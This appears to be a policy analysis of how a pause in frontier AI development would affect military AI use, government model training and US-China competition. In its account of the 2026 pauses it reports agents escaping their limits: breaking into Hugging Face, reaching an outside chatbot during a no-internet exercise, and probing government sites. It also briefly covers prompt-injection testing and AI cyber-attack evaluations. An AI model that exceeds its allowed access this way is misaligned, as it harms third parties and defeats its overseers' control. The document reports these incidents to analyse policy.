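GenAI.mil grew quickly after it launched. Constantin (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that it had 1.5 million daily users by mid-June. "Daily" is probably a mistake, because at the end of August the Pentagon counted only 1.7 million people who had ever used it. Kelley (2026) had given nearly the same total at the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, so the number barely changed over the summer.

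Graham (2026) also reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that by the time weekly users passed 2 million in September, the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok to the platform, which had previously offered only Gemini. The added models may have attracted some of the new users. The department has about 3 million staff, so around a third of them did not use the platform even in that week.

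Many of the platform's users have had little preparation. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on launch day staff found a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and that some had heard nothing about the platform beforehand. Training these people would be a cheap way to get more out of existing models.

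The Cipher Brief argues that armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that people trust in operations. Closing that gap requires clean data, clear rules about who may authorise what, and connections to old systems not designed for AI. A military could work on all of these during a development pause. Estes now works for a security company, but Kane and Chaudhry reach a similar conclusion, that what counts is how widely a military uses a capability, not whether it had the newest system first.

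Based on these dates, the adoption lag seems to be about three years for office work and probably longer for logistics. If so, an armed force could spend much of a three-year pause catching up with models that already exist. It might catch up faster than it does now, because its engineers would not have to redo their fine-tuning for each new base model.

This estimate probably overstates what is left to gain, because some people avoid these models for making things up. When asked about things that don't exist, leading models invented answers up to 94% of the time on the benchmark that Kane and Chaudhry cite. Staff training can teach people to check a model's answers, but it can't stop the model inventing them. A better model might do so less often, so some of the unused capability may be unusable until someone trains one.

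The lag also varies widely between uses. The National Security Agency reportedly adopted Mythos while its department was banning Anthropic's products, which suggests that its cyber staff had few unused capabilities to fall back on. A pause would affect them almost immediately, while an office that has just started using AI to draft contracts could keep improving for years with the model it has.

### The pauses of 2026

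OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then let these jobs resume one by one under tighter controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this second pause on 18 August, its largest planned run and many jobs involving its next model, Astra, were still on hold.

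Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that the company had not paused "all research, training, or customer-facing products". On 31 August, 13 days after the announcement, ChatGPT Mil appeared on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon and OpenAI had agreed on the arrangement in 2025, and there is no sign that the pause delayed it.

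The second pause followed a training exercise on 20 September in which an agent had to find obscure information without internet access. The agent reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France and then sent it 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Staff shut the exercise down two and a half hours after receiving an alert. OpenAI ended that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

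Read literally, this could include customers, since an officer who asks a model to search a database is using inference with a tool. But OpenAI's later wording suggests that it meant only its own research. It said that it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also distinguishes these research settings from those where customers use released models. Judging by OpenAI's wording, then, customers probably kept their tools.

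The Tribune evidently counted its 11 days from the incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* dates the decision to halt training to around 25 September, so the wider halt lasted about six days. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems came up.

OpenAI's statements and the news coverage of them do not mention any loss to government customers in either pause. This is only weak evidence that there was none, since people on classified networks rarely discuss their software in public. Graham's count of 2 million weekly users can't show the effect of the wider halt, because it came out the day before. A halt of a week or two would also be hard to notice in a product that gets a new model every few months.

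A longer halt that included inference might affect OpenAI's military customers more than a similar halt at Anthropic would have affected Anthropic's. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides access only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build its models into weapons or field equipment. OpenAI could cut off those users along with everyone else if it controlled the computers running the models, but it would need the cooperation of the government or a cloud company if either of them controlled the computers.

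Anthropic's delay to its next model is even less informative, because the company had few military users left by the end of November. If the National Security Agency still uses Mythos, it can keep its current version but may have to wait at least six weeks longer for a successor.

### Each use under three kinds of pause

The table assumes a pause of about three years that stops the training of frontier models but allows small training runs and the use of existing models, with no exemption for the military. In the first column, one company pauses and its competitors carry on. The last column follows the draft by Scher and colleagues. "Stagnates" means the model stays about as good as it is now, although staff may still find better ways to use it.

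| Use | One company pauses | National law | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | Continues: other developers can retrain detectors | Continues: retraining is small. Degrades if the law stops small runs too | Continues: retraining stays well below 10^22 FLOP |
| Translating and sorting intercepts | Continues: the agency can fine-tune its model or switch to another | Continues: fine-tuning keeps up with new vocabulary | Continues: ordinary updates need no approval, but very large ones do |
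| Summarising reports and ranking targets | Continues: competitors have similar models | Stagnates: no better base model, though data and testing can improve | Stagnates: no better base model, and inspectors monitor the larger data centres |
| Guiding drones | Continues: the models are small and run on board | Continues: developers can retrain small models against new decoys | Continues: training stays below the threshold |
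| Predicting breakdowns and supply needs | Continues: the main obstacle is unconnected data | Continues: staff can still connect the data | Continues: staff can still connect the data |
| Cyber attack and defence | Stagnates if the paused company is far ahead; otherwise continues | Degrades: foreign attackers get better models while defenders keep the old ones | Stagnates: both sides keep their existing models, and security fixes continue |
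| Office work | Continues: several suppliers offer similar models | Stagnates: answers get no better, but more staff learn to use them | Stagnates: answers get no better, but more staff learn to use them |

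## Could governments develop advanced models themselves while companies paused?

The US government could probably train a frontier model while US companies paused, but it would struggle to do so without their staff. It has the money, and it owns or is building large enough computers, but most of the people who have trained such a model work for those companies. China's government can direct its companies more easily but has fewer good chips.

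Governments could keep developing advanced models if companies paused voluntarily, or if a national law required the pause but did not cover state work. Under an international agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, this would be a "breakout", an attempt to resume forbidden development before others can respond.

### How long a frontier training run would take

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and companies have probably exceeded that since. An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses short, imprecise numbers to save time. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If each achieves half its peak speed, 100,000 of them would do 10^20 operations a second.

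5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 58 days

| Number of H100s | Time for the run | Time for an equally capable model, starting two years later | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58 days | 6 days | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 19 months | 2 months | $310 million | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 16 years | 21 months | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts |

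These times are optimistic because they assume that no chips break down and that the network is fast enough for all the chips to work as one machine. They also leave out the experiments developers do before a large run and the post-training afterward. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise and easier to train with, each run would take about twice as long.

The third column shows the effect of better algorithms, using the estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 H100s would do best to wait two and a half years before starting. The training run would then take about 12 months, so the agency would have its model after three and a half years instead of 16. Waiting helps only if somebody keeps improving the algorithms. A pause that also stopped research would slow those improvements, and a secret programme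 might have to make them on its own.

A 19-month training run makes little sense at present because companies would release several better models before it finished, which is a good reason for governments to buy models instead of training them. During a long pause, however, the best commercial model would stay the same, so a government with 10,000 chips could match and then surpass it.

### Chips, power and money

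The US government already owns one machine that might be large enough, the El Capitan supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which simulates nuclear weapons using about 44,000 AMD chips. Each chip is roughly as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so on the same assumptions El Capitan could finish the run in four to five months. The laboratory would have to put off its weapons work until then, and its engineers might get far less than half the peak speed because the machine was designed for simulations.

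The government is also adding machines designed for AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two for Argonne National Laboratory. Equinox will have 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Solstice will have 100,000. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so Equinox could finish the run in about eight months and Solstice in less than one.

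The US Department of Energy's Equinox supercomputer was due in the first half of 2026, but the announcement gave no date for Solstice, its other new supercomputer, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. In May, gentic.news reported that Equinox was still being set up. The department wants both machines mainly for science, but they are part of its Genesis Mission, whose aims include national security, according to Argonne National Laboratory.

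NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, promises less new computing power than its publicity suggests. The White House gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap, which "should include" high-security AI computing facilities if Congress provides the money. The memorandum doesn't specify how many chips the facilities should have. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes them as a place to run future AI systems, which suggests inference more than training, though well-connected chips can do both.

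Congress has not yet passed a normal budget for the year. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap law funds most federal programmes at last year's levels until 11 December. Such laws usually prevent agencies from starting new projects.

Intelligence agencies keep secret how much computing power they own, and the Pentagon rents much of its computing from cloud companies. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips is plausible because it would need only 14 megawatts, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes.

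Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The chips for the 58-day run would cost about $3 billion, and buildings, networks and failed experiments would add to that. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 for Defense Production Act projects alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Most of that is for things like missiles and minerals, but the request shows that a department of that size could afford a training run.

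### Data and staff

Governments have data that companies lack, such as intercepted calls and secret satellite images. This data would help a model with intelligence work but would not teach it to write or program. To teach those skills, a government would need trillions of words of ordinary text and code, and the kinds of examples and practice tasks that companies have built for post-training. It could copy the public web as companies did, but it would have to buy or recreate much of the rest.

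A government could avoid much of the work of developing a model by starting from an existing open-weight one. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the Pentagon's agreement with Nvidia centres on its Nemotron models, which users can inspect and modify. Reflection AI, another company developing open models, had not released one when it reached its agreement. Government engineers could train Nemotron further during a pause, but they would be starting with a less capable model than the best closed ones.

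The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a scheme in which a company would train a copy of its model in an accredited data centre, using classified material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon wanted to try this first with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Because companies would be adapting their own models to military work, the scheme would give the Pentagon little experience of building a frontier model from scratch.

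Experienced staff would be the hardest thing for governments to replace. Developers learn much of how to train a large model from experience and don't publish it, such as what proportions of data to mix, or what to do when a run becomes unstable after three weeks. Few government employees have this experience. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, MeriTalk reported. That gives officials practice in testing models but not in training them.

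NSPM-11 orders agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in more experts. It also gave officials 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people outside government who could help when needed. The reserve might provide good advisers, but training a frontier model requires a team that works together full-time for months. Some experts would probably also refuse to join. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July statement on pacing AI development, and those who supported a pause because they thought the next model was dangerous would have little reason to build it for the military.

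After losing Anthropic, the Pentagon bought replacements instead of building its own model, which also suggests that building one would be difficult. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, trace the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies to decades of privatising military technology. They wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's account of "minimal disruption". If they are right, even buying an equivalent model took longer than officials admitted.

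### Contracts and the Defense Production Act

The quickest way around the staff problem is to hire the companies. If one company paused, the Pentagon could pay a competitor to continue development. If they all paused voluntarily, it could offer them contracts to resume, and a company might well accept if it had stopped only because its competitors did. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already provide AI services and classified computing, so the work could start in existing secure data centres. A national law requiring a pause would prevent this unless it exempted defence contractors.

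If the companies refused, the government might turn to the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. It could not use the Act to confiscate a data centre, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense points out. The Act's main remaining powers of compulsion are in Title I.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, which it does regularly. The government can also force companies to accept contracts, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities. It has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, so the limits of that power are uncertain.

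Priority over other customers would only get the Pentagon an existing model. Allocation could be more useful, because a paused company would have idle data centres. But it would be hard to justify allocating unused chips because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the president would first have to find that they were scarce, essential to defence and impossible to obtain without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

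An order to train a new model would be legally doubtful. Rozenshtein considers a similar order, for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards. The Act does not clearly authorise the government to demand a product that a company doesn't make, and by default the regulations allow companies to reject such orders. Courts are also sceptical when agencies claim vast powers under ambiguous laws. In the government's favour, the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. This argument might be stronger for an order to train the next model, since AI companies normally do that.

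Even a valid order under the Defense Production Act would not guarantee a working team, because Title I does not cover contracts of employment and researchers could resign. The president also could not use the Act to order work that Congress had since made a crime, so a national pause without a military exemption would override the Act.

No court has settled these questions for AI. The administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act against Anthropic within days, Lawfare reported.

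The Act also allows the government to pay for new industrial capacity, which would be less controversial than compulsion. In October the administration put $42 million towards a gas pipeline and offered up to $50 million for power transmission, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The government could similarly subsidise the power supply for its own data centre.

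Congress may soon restrict the powers of compulsion. The stopgap law extended these powers, which were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit might not restrain a determined president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself.

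### China's routes

In China, the government could largely decide whether companies paused. Its policy of military-civil fusion aims to share technology, staff and equipment between civilian industry and the armed forces. According to The Cipher Brief, the country's centralised system lets officials bring civilian AI companies directly into the army's modernisation. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in February 2026.

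The Cipher Brief also claims that China could put its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States would have to pass a bill first. This exaggerates the difference, since the Pentagon already has contracts with most leading American developers and can sign more without a new law. The more important difference is that a Chinese company would find it much harder than an American one to refuse military work.

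Putting the state in charge of AI development would not give China more chips. A military programme would probably have to take over computing power that companies were using. A halt to commercial training would make this easier by leaving some of that computing power idle. Merging the work of several companies would still be difficult, because they use different software and different mixtures of chips.

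Outsiders know little about what the Chinese state is already training. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China has models it has not made public, so its gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than it looks.

### Specialised military models

Governments can already train specialised models without much help from frontier developers. The 1,000 H100s that would take 16 years to complete the frontier run could finish a 10^22 FLOP run in under three hours and a 10^24 FLOP run in 12 days. Many models that detect vehicles or ships need far less compute than that. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon had contracts for training computer-vision models before it planned to do the same with language models.

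Small models are also useful in places where large ones can't run. In March 2026, the US Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to develop AI that works when an enemy has cut communications. The project is at an early stage, but it doesn't depend on anyone training a larger general model.

### Would a commercial pause push development into secrecy?

One argument against pausing only companies is that governments would continue in secret. They would still want better models, partly because they feared their rivals were building them, and the pause would leave expensive chips idle and skilled researchers without work. A secret programme could also be more dangerous than a commercial one, because outside experts could not test its models and an employee who went public about a problem might go to prison.

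Defenders of a pause can reply that frontier development is too concentrated to move into government quickly or unnoticed. Scher and colleagues point out that it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that only a few companies employ many people who know how to use them. If several hundred of those people left for undisclosed jobs, their colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

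This reply is good if a government has to build a programme from nothing, but much less convincing if it takes over a company's work, because the chips would already be installed and the researchers could stay in their jobs. The takeover might take months instead of years, although security clearances could slow it down. Thousands of employees would know something had changed, but they might not know what the new model was for.

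A short company pause would probably not lead governments to develop advanced models themselves, because no government would reorganise a laboratory to avoid a six-week delay. If all American companies stopped for several years and the law exempted the military, the Pentagon would probably take over some of their work through contracts. The contracts might be public even if the models were secret. Under an international agreement, the same work would be a violation, and a government would have to hide it from foreign inspectors as well as its own public.

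## Would a pause weaken the countries that observed it?

A country that stopped AI development alone would probably lose little military power in the first year, except in cyber operations, but it could fall far behind over several years. If the United States and China both stopped, neither would lose ground to the other as long as both complied. If both stopped but exempted their armed forces, the military competition would continue, and the country with more chips would probably do better.

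### The objection to stopping alone

Since the first call for a pause, American officials have objected that it would let rivals get ahead. In April 2023, Senator Mike Rounds told a Senate hearing that the greater risk was "taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us", according to TechTarget's *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S*. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the idea a month later. Demarest (2023), in *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, quotes him as saying that some people favored "taking a knee for six months" but that neither his department nor the intelligence agencies would do it. He feared that China or Russia would take the lead.

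Cameron Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" in September 2026, but at the same event he said that American technology companies were ahead and would stay ahead, MeriTalk reported. If he is right about their lead, the United States could pause for at least part of that lead without falling behind.

All three men were talking about a pause that rivals would ignore. Whether they are right depends on how soon China could catch up and how soon a better model would strengthen its armed forces.

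### How far behind China is

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by finding an older American model that performs about as well as a new Chinese one and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese company's model performed about as well as an American one released six months earlier.

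A week later, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

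In September, Mozilla estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. It reports that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have tried to prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

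The gap between the US and China looks much smaller in percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 out of 100 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. But scores bunch together near the top of a test, and the difference is larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, about 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic's lost. None of these percentages shows how long it would take to close the gap.

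Six or seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead over China in released models, though unreleased ones could make the true figure quite different. Anthropic's six-week delay is much shorter than that lead, but the six months the 2023 letter asked for would have used up most of it. China is also several years behind in making advanced chips, according to American experts cited by the Hindustan Times in a summary of New York Times reporting. This would make it harder for Chinese companies to go far beyond an American model once they had matched it.

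In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that American officials would consider any lead over China large enough to slow down. She asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that anxiety about losing to China leads people to pick out evidence of Chinese success, for example by mistaking an ambitious plan for an achievement. An official could fairly reply that caution makes sense when China's best models may be secret. But unless officials say how large a lead would be enough, no measurement of the lead can show that a pause is safe.

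### What a lead of months is worth to an army

The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces adopt new models so slowly. If so, giving up that lead would do little to weaken the American military at first.

Suppose the United States paused AI development alone in January 2027, Chinese companies caught up a year later, and both armies took three years to bring a new model into regular use. Chinese troops would start using better models than American troops in about January 2031. If the American pause had ended within a year, the troops might never have noticed it. If it had lasted five years, China's army would by then be adopting models that American companies were not allowed to match.

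Aaron Estes, the former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to data and command systems. A country could work on both during a pause but still fall behind, since the Chinese army would be free to do the same work with newer models.

The adoption lag may also shrink. Now that GenAI.mil exists, the Pentagon can add a new model to a platform its staff already use. If it regularly met its 30-day target, it would benefit sooner from new models and so lose more by pausing alone.

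### Cyber operations

In cyber operations, a small team can use a better model as soon as it arrives, without waiting for a new vehicle or for thousands of soldiers to be retrained. The National Security Agency was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement on 7 April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found the model a step up from earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

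AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete alone with an 80% success rate. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage 16-minute tasks at that rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length models could manage doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than the trend.

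If Chinese companies matched a frozen American model and then improved at that rate for another year, their models could handle tasks nearly six times as long. AISI warns against treating the trend as a forecast. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and nobody knows how well these results carry over to networks with people defending them.

AISI also has models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten attempts, and also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. The improvement came from a newer checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved later in its development, rather than from a new model. A pause that stopped only the training of new models might therefore not have prevented it.

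China's best released models seem further behind American models in cyber operations than in general coding. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a test called The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, and Kimi K3 turned none. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the public versions would have done less.

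Distillation may explain part of the difference. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder considers the cyber results consistent with that. A model trained on answers from the public version of Claude would learn a lot about building websites but much less about breaking into computers, because the public version refuses many requests for help with that.

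Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two earlier Chinese models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open models AISI tested in 2025. AISI treats this gap as time to prepare, during which defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable open model without effective safeguards.

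An American pause would use up this preparation time. Chinese models would catch up, and the NSA would then be defending American networks with a weaker model than its opponents had. The Hindustan Times reports that the agency is testing Mythos on American military networks and as a way to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A recently departed senior official said giving it up completely would be like "unilateral disarmament". The phrase is more convincing here than when Stanley applied it to AI as a whole.

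The effect of a pause by both countries is harder to predict. Defenders could run the best frozen model on their own software and fix the flaws it found, leaving fewer for an attacker with a similar model. This would take years for weapons and power grids that run on old software. An army could also make a frozen model more dangerous by running it for longer. AISI found that models got further in its simulations when they could write more tokens, and that they were probably still improving at 100 million tokens per attempt.

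Exempting militaries from a pause would hurt civilian defenders most. Cyber units on both sides would keep getting better models, while hospitals, banks and power companies would have to defend themselves with the models available when the pause began. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in April that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

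### How long a leader could stop

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a leading country could pause before a rival caught up. Gan imagines a follower six months behind the leader. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader, for example through published papers or distillation.

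In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research adds the same amount each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops, the catch-up time in months is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the monthly gain from the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

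For example, suppose a follower is 100 points behind the leader, gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and closes the remaining gap through diffusion at a rate of 13.2% a month. It starts by gaining 16.6 points a month, and at that speed it would catch up in six months. But it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. After six months the gap is still 31 points and the follower is gaining only about 7.5 points a month, so catching up takes 12 months in all.

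Scher and colleagues assumed that China would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped, because China was roughly that far behind. Gan's model gives a reason to expect it to take longer, but the 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took that figure and the six-month gap from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the full version of the model, where better AI speeds up research, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

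Nobody has measured that share for China. If Chinese companies needed no help from American work and had as many chips as American companies, the model's catch-up time would fall to 4.4 months. The distillation accusations suggest that diffusion is substantial, but the accusers have a political interest in making that claim.

A follower that overtook the leader during a pause would not necessarily stay ahead. In one of Gan's examples, the leader waits three years while continuing to add chips, and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts and, in month 40, still becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This result assumes the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed, which seems low for China.

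A slowdown would be easier for a leader to sustain than a halt. In the model, the follower would never overtake a leader that cut the share of its computing power used for research from half to about 1%. But the follower would come so close that the leader would have almost no time to respond to a surprise.

### How long two countries could keep an agreement

If both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same, and the danger is that one of them secretly resumes. Gan uses the term "response window" for the time the other country has to discover this and restart before it loses its position.

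He gives each outcome a value. If both pause, each country gets 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0, because racing costs more and makes a catastrophe more likely. A country that advances while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. A government that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in a race, so it receives 1.0.

Now suppose a cheating government has a 32% chance of getting caught in time. On average it can expect

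0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

which is what it would get by complying. Monitoring therefore has to achieve at least a 32% chance of detection within the response window. When the window is shorter, inspectors have less time, so they need more intensive monitoring to achieve the same chance. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, and it won't pay more than that for monitoring.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
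|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 in month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would be worth keeping until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the two countries would never sign.

The window shrinks because countries can keep buying chips while training is paused. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. Because returns diminish, he assumes that 16 times the computing power makes research only four times as fast. A follower that starts cheating in month 24 is as far behind as it was on the first day, but its research goes four times faster. Diffusion does not speed up, so the catch-up time falls by about half. If computing power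 doubled every three months, the agreement would stop being worthwhile in month 10.9. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, the window would not shrink for this reason.

If the leader needed two months to get its researchers and data centres working on a new model again, the last worthwhile month would move from 18.9 to 10.9. A promise to do the same safety research, which inspectors could also check, would make cooperation more valuable and extend the last worthwhile month to 25.5.

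Gan describes his inputs as illustrative and has no evidence for the values he gives to survival and control, so the months are not predictions of how long a treaty would last. The model's standard for monitoring is also low, with only a 32% chance of detecting a government that cheats. Reducing the chance that cheating succeeds from 68% to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that would place a burden of 5.2 in the model's units on each country, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

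A pause can be harder to enforce if AI is extremely dangerous. Gan's scenario gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, much higher than the risk assumed in the values above. When he uses the 80% figure, a country that catches its rival cheating would at first do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable after six months of safety research, but the agreement is worth keeping only until month 10.4.

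The model treats a country as having lost its position once a rival develops a better AI system. It does not measure military power, so it ignores how long the rival's army takes to use the new system. Ignoring that delay is probably too pessimistic for logistics or targeting, where adoption takes years, but it may be about right for cyber operations.

### Security reasons to stop

A country's own AI can also endanger it. The Federation of American Scientists argued in March 2026 that AI companies still lacked mature ways to test their models for high-stakes national security work, while the Pentagon was trying to remove obstacles to deployment. It warned that a manipulated or faulty model inside a military process could spread its errors quickly. For example, if one model wrongly summarised a report, another might use the summary to rank targets, and an officer might see only the ranking.

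A development pause would leave today's unreliable models in service, but testers would benefit from the extra time. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer measure how capable it is. AISI is developing harder ones.

A pause could also delay improvements in reliability. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack models by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these attacks better than other open Chinese models, but not as well as the best American ones. If better training explains these differences, armed forces have a security reason to want the next model. An agreement could allow some post-training to improve resistance to attacks, although inspectors might struggle to distinguish it from training that made the model more capable.

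Losing control of a model would be worse than deploying an unreliable one. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to complete a test, and an agent that behaved similarly on a military network could do much more damage. Gan's scenario illustrates how a pause might reduce the risk. If the leading country stopped alone for a year and continued its safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%. If both countries stopped, it would fall to 27% with a one-year pause and 7% with a two-year pause.

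By these figures, one country could get most of the benefit of a one-year pause without an agreement. But the starting risk is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a measurement. The figures also assume that the danger ends once the first country has built AI better than human experts, perhaps because it uses that AI to protect everyone. If the follower's work remained dangerous until it had built such AI too, the chance of catastrophe would be 79% after a two-year joint pause, compared with 99% for a race. The result depends more on this assumption than on the length of the pause.

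A pause might also reduce the pressure to strike first. If China's leaders expected the United States to have a model within a year that could disable their command networks, they would have a reason to attack American data centres, or to start a war they would otherwise avoid, while they could still hope to win it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said that comparing AI to "digital nuclear weapons" is not misplaced, according to the Hindustan Times. People who believe that are more likely to consider such an attack.

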